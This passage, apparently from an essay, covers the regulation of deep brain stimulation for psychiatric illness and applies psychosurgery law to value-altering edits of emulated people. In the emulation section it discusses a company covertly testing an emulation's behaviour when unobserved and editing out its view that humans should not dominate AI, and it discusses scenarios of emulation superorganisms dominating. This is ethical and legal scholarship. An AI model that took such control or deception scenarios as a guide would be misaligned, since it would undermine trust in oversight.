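A company could use the humanitarian route for depression only with an even more strained reading of the population limit. Abbott (2024) estimates that about 2.8 million Americans a year are diagnosed with treatment-resistant depression. Companies have therefore had to run controlled trials, and the first large one failed.

St. Jude Medical's BROADEN trial stimulated an area beneath the front of the cingulate region and ended after an interim analysis suggested it was unlikely to succeed. *Abbott Reentry in DBS Depression a Boost for Market* (Cavuoto, 2022) reports that the FDA halted the trial in 2012. Abbott, which bought St. Jude in 2017, says St. Jude made that decision itself, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott’s Plan For DBS Depression Therapy Wins FDA’s Breakthrough Designation*. In 2019 Mayberg published encouraging results from patients followed for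 four to eight years. Both results can be right if the benefit takes longer to appear than BROADEN allowed. But depression can also lift over several years for other reasons, so following only treated patients cannot show whether stimulation caused the improvement.

Abbott is testing the same region in a trial called TRANSCEND, whose start it announced in September 2024. Mount Sinai performed the first implant (Mount Sinai, 2025). All participants have the surgery, but the control group receives sham stimulation until doctors turn on everyone's device after 12 months, Clinical Trials Arena reports. The trial was still recruiting in June 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*, so full results are at least a year away. DBS for depression remains experimental in the United States until the FDA approves it. The FDA has given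 Abbott's system a "breakthrough" designation, but this only speeds up development and review.

Researchers can run a placebo-controlled trial of deep brain stimulation because they can leave an implant switched off. George Annas complained in 1977 that studies of psychosurgery could not rule out a placebo effect, and a lesion is much harder to fake convincingly. The control group accepts the risks of brain surgery a year before they could benefit from it. It is fair to ask this of a volunteer who understands it, but severely depressed people may agree because they assume that the surgery itself will help.

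In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China announced results from a "closed-loop" system, which adjusts its stimulation in response to brain activity. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients improved and five went into remission, within one to eight weeks. The study had no control group, and with only six patients, the true remission rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The company that the team's leader founded plans the trials needed for registration in 2027.

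### European device law

Medtronic's system also received a European CE mark for OCD in 2009, which allows a company to sell a device across the European Union. Clinica's *Medtronic CE marks Reclaim DBS device for OCD* reports the company's estimate that more than 1,000 Europeans a year could benefit. The surgeons' task force points out that the mark covered only the safety of one company's electrode in one part of the brain. It did not certify that the treatment worked or specify how doctors should choose patients. Public insurers in several European countries agreed to pay for the treatment, but others did not.

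A newer EU regulation, in force for most purposes since May 2021, requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers. Certificates issued under the old rules eventually expire, and it is unclear whether Medtronic's certificate for OCD is still valid.

Like the FDA, European device regulators do not assess individual patients. Whether anyone else does depends on each country's mental health law. Pugh and colleagues cite a 2002 European Commission report that found specific rules on psychosurgery in only five member states: Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom.

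### Is stimulation psychosurgery?

A patient's right to independent review may depend on a few words in a definition. The table gives examples, mostly from Chandler and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | What the law covers | Position of psychiatric DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Destroying brain tissue or its functioning, and DBS by name | Same safeguards as ablative surgery |
| Victoria | Lesions, and stimulation through electrodes without a lesion | Tribunal must approve |
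| Queensland | Destruction of tissue, with a separate category for other brain procedures | Tribunal must approve, although ablative surgery is a crime |
| Ontario | Destruction of normal tissue, and implanted electrodes | Counts as psychosurgery, so patients who cannot consent may not have it |
| England and Wales | Destroying brain tissue or its functioning | Not covered, according to the regulator |

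Stahl and colleagues argue that psychiatric DBS is a more precise form of psychosurgery and raises the same concerns that led to the earlier laws. Many researchers reply that the two are substantially different because stimulation destroys almost no brain tissue. In 2014, FDA records listed Medtronic's OCD system as an implanted brain stimulator "for behavior modification", a phrase close to many legal definitions of psychosurgery, but by 2017 the agency had renamed the category after OCD.

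Damage from deep brain stimulation is usually not permanent, unlike damage from a lesion. But both treatments are meant to change what a person feels or does, and both require someone to judge whether a very ill patient has freely agreed to brain surgery. Lawmakers can therefore apply the same consent rules to both but require different amounts of evidence.

Laws that name the technique can still define it too narrowly or too broadly. Scotland's regulations describe a control unit "inserted in the chest", but surgeons sometimes put it elsewhere, and read literally, the regulations would not protect those patients. Queensland's phrase, "a procedure on the brain", is so broad that it might cover magnetic stimulation from outside the skull. Scotland deals with this better by applying the lighter safeguards for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) to magnetic stimulation and to stimulation of the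 vagus nerve in the neck.

Definitions based on purpose fail in other cases. Chandler and colleagues describe two patients whose long-standing OCD symptoms eased after they had DBS for Parkinson's disease. They also discuss patients whose Parkinson's drugs make them gamble compulsively, and who have DBS so that they can take less medication. The operation treats a movement disorder, but the patient may want it mainly to stop gambling. A surgeon could honestly give either purpose as the primary one.

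### The gap in England and Wales

The Care Quality Commission takes the view that section 57 of the Mental Health Act does not cover deep brain stimulation (DBS). Someone might argue that it does, because a current strong enough to imitate a lesion destroys the functioning of brain tissue, at least while the current is on. Pugh and colleagues conclude that doctors could lawfully give DBS to a detained patient without consent and, for the first three months of treatment, without independent approval. They call this ethically unacceptable.

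They cite no case in which this happened, and a surgeon who tried it would probably face objections from the hospital and the medical regulator. A detained patient still should not have to rely on those objections to avoid DBS, when the law lets the same patient refuse a cingulotomy unless it is immediately necessary to save their life.

The Care Quality Commission wanted to bring DBS under section 57 of the Mental Health Act. Pugh and colleagues opposed making that change alone, because the Act's emergency rules are looser for reversible treatments. Once a patient has an implant that has caused no serious physical problems, turning on the current could count as reversible and not hazardous. Doctors could then lawfully turn it on without consent to stop the patient from behaving violently. An amendment meant to protect patients could therefore permit one of the uses of DBS that people fear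 most, even though professional guidelines reject DBS for law enforcement or social purposes.

It would also give DBS stricter rules than ECT in ordinary circumstances but weaker ones in an emergency, although the evidence for ECT is far better. Doctors cannot use the emergency rules to give ECT for violence or serious suffering. Pugh and colleagues therefore proposed separate rules for DBS, with emergency exceptions only to save life or prevent a serious deterioration.

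Even that exception is too wide for the implant operation, which takes too much planning to be used in a sudden crisis. Parliament could forbid implantation without consent and let doctors restart an existing device in an emergency only if the patient had agreed beforehand.

They also proposed that certifiers apply the wider capacity test in the Mental Capacity Act, because stimulation may change how much weight the patient gives to different facts. They thought DBS needed this test more than ablative surgery did, partly because a review had found little evidence that ablative surgery affects personality. Later cingulotomy studies found reduced spontaneity, which makes that comparison doubtful. Their better reason is that DBS continues for years, so the patient may have to make new decisions about it after it has begun to affect her values.

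The Mental Health Act 2025 will write the wider test into section 57, but it appears to leave the list of covered operations unchanged, so a patient whose doctors propose DBS will not benefit. Ministers could add DBS to the list by regulation, as they did with hormone implants. Doing so without changing the emergency rules would create the problem that Pugh and colleagues described.

### What switching it off can undo

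If deep brain stimulation (DBS) makes a patient reckless or apathetic, doctors can reduce the current, and surgeons can remove the hardware. Trying DBS first also leaves more treatments available. A patient whose stimulation fails may still be able to have a capsulotomy, but Medtronic's criteria exclude patients from DBS if they have already had surgery to destroy the target region.

None of this undoes the operation, and a bleed or infection during implantation can do permanent harm before anyone turns on the current. Pugh and colleagues also note that doctors have linked stimulation to adverse changes in thinking, behaviour and patients' sense of themselves, and that experts dispute how fully DBS can be reversed. Some consequences would outlast the stimulation in any case. If a patient leaves her husband or spends her savings while the settings are wrong, lowering the current will not restore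 her marriage or her money.

Stopping may also harm patients when the treatment works. Medtronic tells patients in *Benefits and Risks DBS Therapy for OCD* that their symptoms will return if stimulation stops. A man who dislikes how DBS has changed him may have to choose between that change and a disabling illness, so keeping the device on does not show that he is content with it.

A harder case is the patient who has changed and does not mind. Suppose a cautious woman becomes impulsive under stimulation, loses interest in her children, and refuses to let her psychiatrist lower the current because she has never felt better. If she has capacity, her refusal would normally count, although the treatment may be the reason she is refusing. Pugh and colleagues suggest asking patients about their understanding and reasons at several stages, before and during treatment, with contributions from relatives,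 doctors and patient advocates. She could also write down before surgery which changes would make her want the settings reduced. If those changes occurred, an independent reviewer should see her. Her earlier statement should not settle the matter automatically, since people can change their minds for good reasons even during stimulation.

With DBS, doctors can ask the patient what she wants with the current on and again with it off, which was impossible with lobotomy. Her answer with it off may reflect returning depression, so it is not automatically the truer one. But if she wants to continue treatment both times, her approval is much better evidence than the contentment of Rylander's patients, who could not be returned to their state before surgery and asked whether they objected.

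Reversibility is therefore a good reason to allow DBS even where lesions are banned, as in Queensland, and to permit trials on less evidence. But it is a weak argument for skipping an independent check of consent before surgery, because the patient cannot later take back the decision to have the operation. In Victoria, that check takes at most 30 business days.

### Changes after the review

Reviewers approve an implant once, but doctors keep adjusting its settings. Victoria's definition covers stimulation "on the same or on separate occasions", so a single approval presumably covers every later session. Two years later, the patient's settings may differ from those the Tribunal heard about.

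In 2017 the FDA took nearly three months to approve new test equipment for manufacturing Medtronic's OCD system, but no federal rule required anyone outside the clinic to review a change in the current reaching a patient's brain. The difference makes some sense, because a manufacturing fault could injure every patient, and a doctor must be able to respond quickly when one patient becomes manic. Requiring a hearing for every adjustment would leave people with bad settings for weeks.

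A better rule would have reviewers approve a purpose and a range of settings, and let the doctor work freely within those limits. A new purpose would need a new review. If doctors implanted electrodes to relieve a man's obsessions and later wanted to use them to make him less aggressive on the ward, he would need the same protection as someone facing a first operation. A patient would also need that protection if relatives reported a marked change in what he cared about, even if the settings had stayed within the approved range.

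Adaptive systems make the range more important. Kusterbeck describes devices that change their own settings, sometimes without a clinician's oversight or the patient's awareness. Chandler and colleagues expect machine learning to make such systems more flexible and complex. Automatic adjustment could help a patient whose symptoms vary from hour to hour, but the patient might not know whether a change in mood came from the device. The device should therefore keep a record that the patient and an independent doctor can read.

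### When support ends

Unlike a lesion, an implant depends on a manufacturer. It needs programming, repairs and eventually a new battery, and the patient may lose the benefit if nobody provides them. Neurotech Reports describes what happened when Northstar, which made a stimulator for the brain's outer layer, went out of business. Patients whose depression had responded to treatment had to have their implants removed, so a treatment they had consented to as reversible was reversed against their interests.

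The newsletter uses this case and that of Cyberkinetics to argue for faster approval. Cyberkinetics ran out of money while waiting for a humanitarian exemption for a spinal cord device, and people with injuries lost the hope of getting it. Quicker decisions might have saved the company. But a firm that cannot survive the wait for approval may not last long enough to support patients for life, and approving its device sooner would leave more people depending on the firm.

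The humanitarian exemption adds to the risk that a manufacturer will stop supporting its device. In 2009 Medtronic could recover only its costs from the OCD system, so it had little financial reason to keep supporting a treatment that few people received. Large companies can also leave a field without going bankrupt, as St. Jude did when it stopped pursuing psychiatric DBS after the BROADEN trial.

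Trials raise the same problem when they reach their scheduled end. In a discussion of DBS for Alzheimer's disease, Neurotech Reports cites ethicists who asked whether the implant would stay in after the study, who would pay for it, and whether participants would still have the capacity to consent as the trial went on. By the time the sponsor's funding ran out, a person with dementia might be unable to decide whether to have the implant removed.

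Regulators could require the sponsor to set aside money, before the first operation, to maintain each implant for as long as it helps and to remove it if the patient wishes. This would make trials more expensive and might prevent some small companies from running them. Without such a fund, however, patients have to pay these costs themselves, and those who cannot may become severely ill again.

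## Brain emulation and proposals for governing edits to emulated people

Nobody has yet built an emulated person, but such a person would depend on whoever ran the computer for everything, including what she cared about from one day to the next. A patient with a brain implant is less dependent, relying on a company for repairs and batteries.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to reproduce the original brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

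If a faithful emulation has a mind, editing it would change the causes of someone's choices, whereas editing the diary model would change how the model writes. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could plausibly have "a mind and moral rights". Bostrom and Shulman (2023) go further in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, saying that a sufficiently faithful human emulation would be conscious, though they put all their propositions forward "very tentatively". Other philosophers, such as John Searle, have denied that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

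### Which brains researchers have mapped and modelled

The table shows what researchers had achieved by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Map of the wiring | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, for about ten individuals | Basic behaviours, with a simulated body and surroundings |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Neural responses, and circuits for feeding and grooming |
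| Larval zebrafish | Images of the whole brain, with tracing and checking unfinished | Control of eye position, and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with algorithms inferring the connections |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Only tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

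In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and that the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The fly cannot form memories or learn to care about anything new, because the connections in the model never change with experience.

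A human emulation is much further away. Researchers would need about 1.4 million samples the size of the existing human sample to cover a whole brain, and they have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Mapping cost about $100 per neuron in the recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

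The cost of mapping brains may keep falling quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that checking a mouse brain's wiring by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues were reporting that AI had cut the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging.

A wiring map does not show what each connection does. Most maps leave out the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody can yet infer a brain's activity from its structure. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Current models mostly omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. These gaps matter especially for values because motivation depends heavily on neuromodulators and people acquire most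 of what they care about through years of learning.

Computers have already run neural networks nearly as large as the human brain. One model of the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons and took ten minutes to simulate one second of activity. But it did not copy any one person's brain, so it had nobody's values to preserve or change. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The model will be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduces the brain's internal causes.

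The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists helped write the 2025 report, says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". AI could shorten that by automating more of the research. It could also produce a working emulation before anyone understands how it works, since a circuit can be copied without knowing what it does. The first people to edit an emulation might then be in much the same position as Moniz, who cut fibres without knowing what they did.

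### Why someone might edit an emulated person

The most sympathetic motive for editing an emulated person is treatment. The emulation might have inherited depression or an obsession from the original, or the copying might have introduced a new disorder. Even repairing a copying error could change the person's values. Suppose an emulation no longer loves the original's husband and is content with that. Restoring the love would make her more like the original, but against her own wishes.

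Emulated people might also want to change themselves. Bostrom and Shulman mention breaking addictions, keeping promises, becoming more virtuous, enjoying life more and coping better with adversity. Many people already pursue these aims through therapy, religion or medication, and it would be hard to justify forbidding an emulated adult from using a faster method.

Employers would also have reason to alter emulated workers to make them more productive. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes training thousands or millions of copies of one worker in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Engineers could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, genetic changes or neurosurgery. Shulman expects that most such alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally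 ill, but a few might make them more productive.

An employer or government might want emulations it could trust with an army, a police force or a dangerous laboratory. In Shulman's main method for this, the employer tests copies in staged situations, observes their software directly, saves one whose loyalties it likes, and runs fresh copies of that saved state. Each copy works for a short time and is deleted before experience can change its values. This method requires no editing, so a law that regulated only edits would not cover it, even though it gives the employer much the same control.

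### What Shulman and Hanson predict

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such groups would come to dominate an unregulated market. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which might multiply output several times. Members of a superorganism would not object to this, unlike workers who cared about their own survival. Because copies are cheap, wages would fall until they barely paid for the hardware, and groups with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for computers.

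The argument requires people who would accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. As he acknowledges, the survey question concerns a person's successors, not copies that exist alongside her, so it is weak evidence that anyone would die for a sibling copy. But an employer would need only a few willing people, since it could copy each of them any number of times.

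Shulman expects superorganisms to prevail unless some form of global governance prevents it. Regulation by individual governments makes this less certain, but he argues that emulations might double the size of an economy in weeks, so a country that restricted them could soon fall behind one that did not. The same competition could force firms to adopt edits that raised output at the risk of insanity or changed values.

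Shulman briefly suggests shaping the first emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", in the hope that any superorganisms they formed would keep more human values. This might be safer than leaving the outcome to the market, but an employer would use the same methods to produce an obedient workforce. Shulman does not say who should decide which values are benevolent, or set out rules for an emulation's consent to being changed.

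The economist Robin Hanson also expects competition to determine what emulated people are like. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he predicts that most emulations would descend from a small number of unusually productive humans. He assumes that early emulations would be too poorly understood for extensive redesign, so employers would gain more from choosing whom to copy and making modest tweaks than from rebuilding minds. He offers the book as a forecast of what would happen with little regulation, not as a plan. In an earlier blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated Shulman's paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world, which he had debated with its best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

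If Hanson is right about how little the engineers would understand, precise changes to a person's values would come later than selection and crude adjustment. That would leave some time to make rules for edits, but edits made with so little understanding are also more likely to have unintended effects.

### What other authors recommend

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) asks how ethical concerns should affect policy for developing the field. Because the moral status of virtual animals is uncertain, he proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. The same reasoning, applied to an emulated human, would require at least the consent that a surgeon needs from a patient. Reporting on Sandberg's work, Gizmodo warned that emulations might have no privacy and could be copied, instantly erased or edited.

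Bostrom and Shulman give the most specific proposals about edits. They fear that people will misjudge a change to their own motives and then, because of their new motives, not want to reverse it. Employers, religious authorities, political movements or relatives might press people to become more loyal, and governments might force them to. Bostrom and Shulman suggest safeguards including stricter standards for informed consent and limits on some kinds of modification. They also advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the desire to undo them.

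The most original safeguard proposed for edits to emulated people is to let an earlier saved state of the person observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The saved state could object, for example, if she saw that her edited self had stopped calling her children, a protection that no lobotomy patient had.

A saved state from before an edit can judge the edit reliably only if nobody has tampered with her and she is free to answer. If the employer owns both versions, she may approve the edit because she fears deletion, much as Louis Smith agreed to surgery partly to improve his chances of release. She might also reject a good change because she has not lived with it. Once she has been running long enough to judge the edit, she is a second person with her own interest in what happens to her afterwards.

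Someone would also have to discover secret edits. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to inspect privately owned computers, perhaps through something like child protection services. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Somebody else would be erasing this inspector's memories, so its consent would need protection too.

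Bostrom and Shulman do not think consent is enough by itself, because somebody might engineer it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) shows how easy satisfaction might be to produce. A designer could create a mind whose only wish was that somebody press a particular red button once, and could even add a second wish, to have the first one. The paper is discussing new minds, but if an editor could give an existing person such wishes, her satisfaction afterwards would be even weaker evidence that the edit helped her than a lobotomy patient's satisfaction is that the operation helped.

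Bradley and Saad (2025) criticize such editing in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then trains to be safe and useful. When Emma starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this "wrongful brainwashing", one of ten wrongs they think such a company would likely commit.

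They argue that Emma's consent would not solve the problem. She cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent. The company must deceive her to test how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching, so she cannot be properly informed. The changes mainly benefit other people, which calls for stronger proof of consent, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Because her mind keeps changing, her agreement at one stage does not show that she agrees at the next.

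These objections apply most clearly to a mind that a company assembles for its own purposes. An emulation of an adult would begin with that adult's memories and judgment, so someone could ask for her consent before the first edit. If she wanted to lose a phobia, nobody would need to deceive her, and she would be the main person to benefit. The last objection still applies, because after several edits, her willingness to accept the next one may be a result of the earlier ones.

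The company might answer that an emulation with dangerous goals could do enormous harm, so altering her goals is the lesser evil. Bradley and Saad accept that there is a strong moral reason to align such a mind once it exists, but they reply that the company created the danger by making her, and that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders in the same way. They recommend delaying such systems until developers have resolved the ethical problems. That is a persuasive reason not to build Emma, but it gives little guidance to a regulator dealing with an emulation that already exists.

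*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes considering a ban on simulating living people without their consent. It also suggests minimum standards for any sentient digital mind that people allow to exist. Such a mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. But a right to refuse tasks would offer little protection if an employer could edit away the mind's wish to refuse.

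These proposals make little use of the history of psychosurgery. Shulman mentions neurosurgery only as something software could imitate, and Shulman and Bostrom mention brain surgery as an expensive way to make biological humans happier. Bostrom and Shulman's proposals on mental modification include stricter consent requirements and limits on certain changes, as the psychosurgery laws of the 1970s did, but do not cite those laws. Bradley and Saad compare Emma's consent to a kidney donor's. Psychosurgery is a closer comparison because, unlike kidney donation, it can alter the mind with which the patient later judges the decision.

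### Would existing law protect an emulated person?

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. The owner of the computer could probably treat an edit to a digital person as a change to its own software. The law might well punish an outsider who broke in and made the same edit, but for a wrong against the owner rather than the digital person.

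Chile has gone further than any other country in explicitly protecting the mind. A 2021 amendment to its constitution requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and information derived from it. But the constitution gives these rights to persons, and Chile's Civil Code defines persons as individuals of the human species, whose legal existence begins at birth. An emulation is not born and arguably belongs to no species. A Chilean court could interpret "persons" in the constitution more broadly than the code does, but the constitution's wording does not require this.

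Chile's constitutional amendment may protect the person being emulated more than the emulation. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. A living person might use that ruling against a company that planned to build an emulation from her brain data. The ruling would be less useful after her death, which matters because current methods for mapping individual synapses work only on dead tissue.

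In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It concerns technology that measures or acts on the nervous system, so it would clearly cover scanning a living brain. To apply it to later edits of the resulting emulation, a government would have to treat software as a nervous system and the emulation as a holder of human rights. The recommendation does not settle either point, but a government could do so in its own legislation.

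In the United States, Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, non-human animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognize artificial intelligence as a legal person. An emulation's lawyer could argue that these laws do not apply because the emulation's intelligence is a copy of a natural one. That argument is reasonable, but the emulation would still be software running on a machine, and a court would probably apply the statutes unless the legislature made an exception.

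These statutes still allow some kinds of protection. Idaho denies personhood to animals but punishes cruelty to them, so it could also make certain edits a crime without recognizing emulations as persons. But the psychosurgery laws depend on a patient whose refusal has legal force. Animals have no such legal power, and an emulated person protected in the same way would have to rely on an official to object for her.

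## Applying psychosurgery law to value-altering edits

A legislature that recognized emulated people as persons could extend the psychosurgery laws to them. Because those laws assume a surgeon, a hospital and one patient with one brain, some would not protect an emulated person at all, though others would protect her well.

### An illustration: the worker who agrees

Ines is an emulated copywriter. The company that owns her computer decides each month whether to keep running her. It asks her to write sales messages to people who have just lost a relative, and she objects because she thinks the messages exploit their grief. The company proposes an edit that would remove the objection without changing her memory or skill. Nobody threatens her, and she agrees.

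No psychosurgery rule, as written, covers Ines, because she has no tissue to cut or implant with an electrode. The table treats each rule as if lawmakers had extended it to edits and otherwise left it unchanged.

| Rule | Result for Ines | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| *Kaimowitz* | Refuses, for now | She depends on the company, and the edit is experimental |
| The Commission's scheme for confined patients | Refuses | The edit does not treat an illness |
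| Section 57 in England and Wales | No answer | It covers only treatment for mental disorder |
| A ban like that of New South Wales | Refuses, unless Ines makes the edit herself | It covers procedures on "another person" |
| Device approval | May permit the sale of the editing tool | It does not examine her consent |

The Wayne County Circuit Court would have found Ines's agreement involuntary, because the company controls whether she has another month, much as Louis Smith's doctors controlled his lamp and his picnics. But the judges left room for operations that became accepted practice, and a company that had already edited ten thousand workers could argue that its edit qualified. The court's constitutional grounds would not help her either, because they restrain the state and her operator is a private firm.

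The Commission's rule is harder to get around. According to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report, the Commission said that psychosurgery should be prohibited except to treat an individual patient, and Ines is not ill. If the company found a doctor willing to call her objection an anxiety disorder, she would still get a lawyer and a court hearing. The judge would have to make sure that nobody had unduly influenced her by promising release "or otherwise", and another month of existence is clearly an inducement.

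The Commission wanted to forbid non-medical uses, but section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* does not cover them, so the company could avoid review by admitting that it was not treating anyone. If the section did apply, three outsiders would have to certify that Ines understood the edit and had consented. The section does not refer to pressure, though a careful certifier would not count agreement given out of fear as consent.

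The New South Wales ban applies whatever the patient wants, but according to Chandler and colleagues it prohibits psychosurgery on "another person". That wording leaves no practical gap for surgery, because patients cannot realistically operate on their own brains. But Ines might be able to run the edit herself, with the company only supplying the tool, and a ban worded this way might not cover that.

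A device regulator would ask whether the tool worked safely for its stated use. If that use were "reducing task refusal", the tool would easily pass its trial, since edited workers would stop refusing. The regulator might also decide that the tool was not a medical product and decline to regulate it.

### What should trigger review

Under psychosurgery laws, an operation's method or purpose determines whether it needs review. Method is a poor test for software edits. Every conversation Ines has changes her emulated brain a little, so a rule covering all changes would cover even her conversations. A list of specific techniques would soon go out of date. Chandler and colleagues favour statutes that, like Scotland's, name some procedures and let officials add others by regulation. This would shorten the delay in covering new techniques but not eliminate it.

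Purpose carries over better because it does not depend on technique. It still has its old weakness, which is that the company describes its own purpose and could call Ines's edit a productivity update. A rule therefore also needs a test based on effects.

Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, offer a definition that does so. They propose that deep brain stimulation counts as mind control if it changes a person's behaviour, the person did not consent to that change, and whoever controls the stimulator intended it. They apply this definition to an epilepsy patient of the researcher José Delgado. When Delgado's team stimulated the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, the reserved man became friendly within 30 seconds, then joked and sang loudly. The first time was an accident, but the team saw the effect in three separate sessions, and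 Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the repeats were intentional. There is no record that the man wanted the change.

The same reasoning applies to people who can be copied. Once a company has seen an edit weaken one worker's attachment to her family, it cannot call that result a side effect in the next worker. Koivuniemi and Otto also discuss a man whose anxiety did not improve under stimulation but whose alcohol dependence did. They think his doctors needed his consent to keep treating the drinking, even though the change was welcome. An edit that unexpectedly alters something should require new consent too.

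Their consent criterion makes sense in a definition of wrongdoing, but it should not determine whether an edit is reviewed. The reviewers have to find out whether Ines really consented, so her signature cannot exempt the company from review.

The new rule would require review of any direct change that is intended to alter what a person cares about, or foreseeably will, even if she makes it herself. It would also have to cover replacing a person with an earlier saved version, which no surgeon could do. Suppose Ines formed her objection when her father died. The company could get rid of the same value without editing anything, by deleting her and loading a version saved the year before his death, who has no objection.

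### Consent when someone else controls everything

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about prisoners. Yoon (2024), in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, considers drugs or brain procedures that might improve offenders' empathy or emotional control. Yoon rejects forcing them on anyone, arguing that rights to bodily and mental integrity protect a person as he is, even from changes that would improve him. But Yoon would allow them if the offender consented with enough medical and legal information, even if a good result could lead to a parole review.

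Paul Freund, a Harvard law professor whom the Detroit judges quoted, opposed any promise of parole to prisoners who took part in experiments, because he thought a promise of reward could overcome the will as effectively as a threat. He also warned against parole boards routinely turning down prisoners who had not taken part, because other prisoners would notice.

Yoon's argument is more persuasive for a prisoner than for Ines. A prisoner who refuses serves the sentence a court has already fixed, whereas the company decides what happens to Ines if she refuses, and it can choose deletion. Yoon also allows for voluntary treatment only where it does not directly produce a specific behaviour. A treatment that helped a man control his temper might meet that condition, but an edit to make Ines write one kind of message would not.

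Freund's rule that nobody may reward consent with freedom or punish refusal carries over to value-altering edits. The new rule would have to guarantee that a person can refuse an edit and keep running. Before anyone asks Ines about the edit, an independent host should hold enough money to keep her running whatever she answers, so that she would continue to exist even if the company stopped employing her. The guarantee would also have to cover her speed and living conditions, since a company could otherwise punish her by running her so slowly that her friends aged ten years during one of her afternoons. This would be expensive, but a company could avoid the expense by not seeking to edit her values.

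Even a guarantee might come too late. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes people who come to want what their society demands because, if they only pretended to, they might slip up and be punished. The post suggests that consent based on such preferences is less than fully effective. After years under the company's control, Ines might sincerely want to lose her objection for the same reason. This cannot invalidate every choice a dependent person makes, because ordinary employees also adapt to their employers. But it is a good reason to let her live under the guarantee for some time before anyone asks for her consent.

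Copying digital minds creates a problem that did not arise with psychosurgery in prisons. A *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* quotes Bostrom and Shulman's warning that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such compliance. If 999 workers refuse an edit and one freely accepts, the company can make a thousand copies of her and dismiss the others. Her consent is valid, but it lets the company get around the others' refusals. Approval for an edit should therefore cover only one running person, and copying her afterward should require separate permission.

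### Evidence, and the copies it comes from

The Commission's rule that evidence should come first from patients outside institutions applies in principle to emulated people, but every emulated person depends on some computer. The closest to a free volunteer would be someone who owned her hardware or had guaranteed hosting.

Chandler and colleagues point out a drawback of the Commission's rule. Some problems, such as aggression linked to intellectual disability, occur mainly in people who cannot consent, so there may never be evidence from patients who can. The lack of such evidence would not harm Ines, because if no emulated person with secure hosting ever wants to lose her objection to distasteful work, that is evidence that the edit benefits employers.

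Copying also allows a better test. Surgeons had to predict a patient's result from other patients, whereas an engineer could edit a copy of Ines and observe the effects on the copy. But the copy would be a research subject. Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues ask whether laboratory-grown brain tissue that seemed to have experiences would deserve the protections given to human or animal subjects. Live Science, reporting on Sandberg's work, raises a similar worry about experiments on emulated animals. A faithful copy of an adult is a much clearer case than either, because she can say that she does not want to take part.

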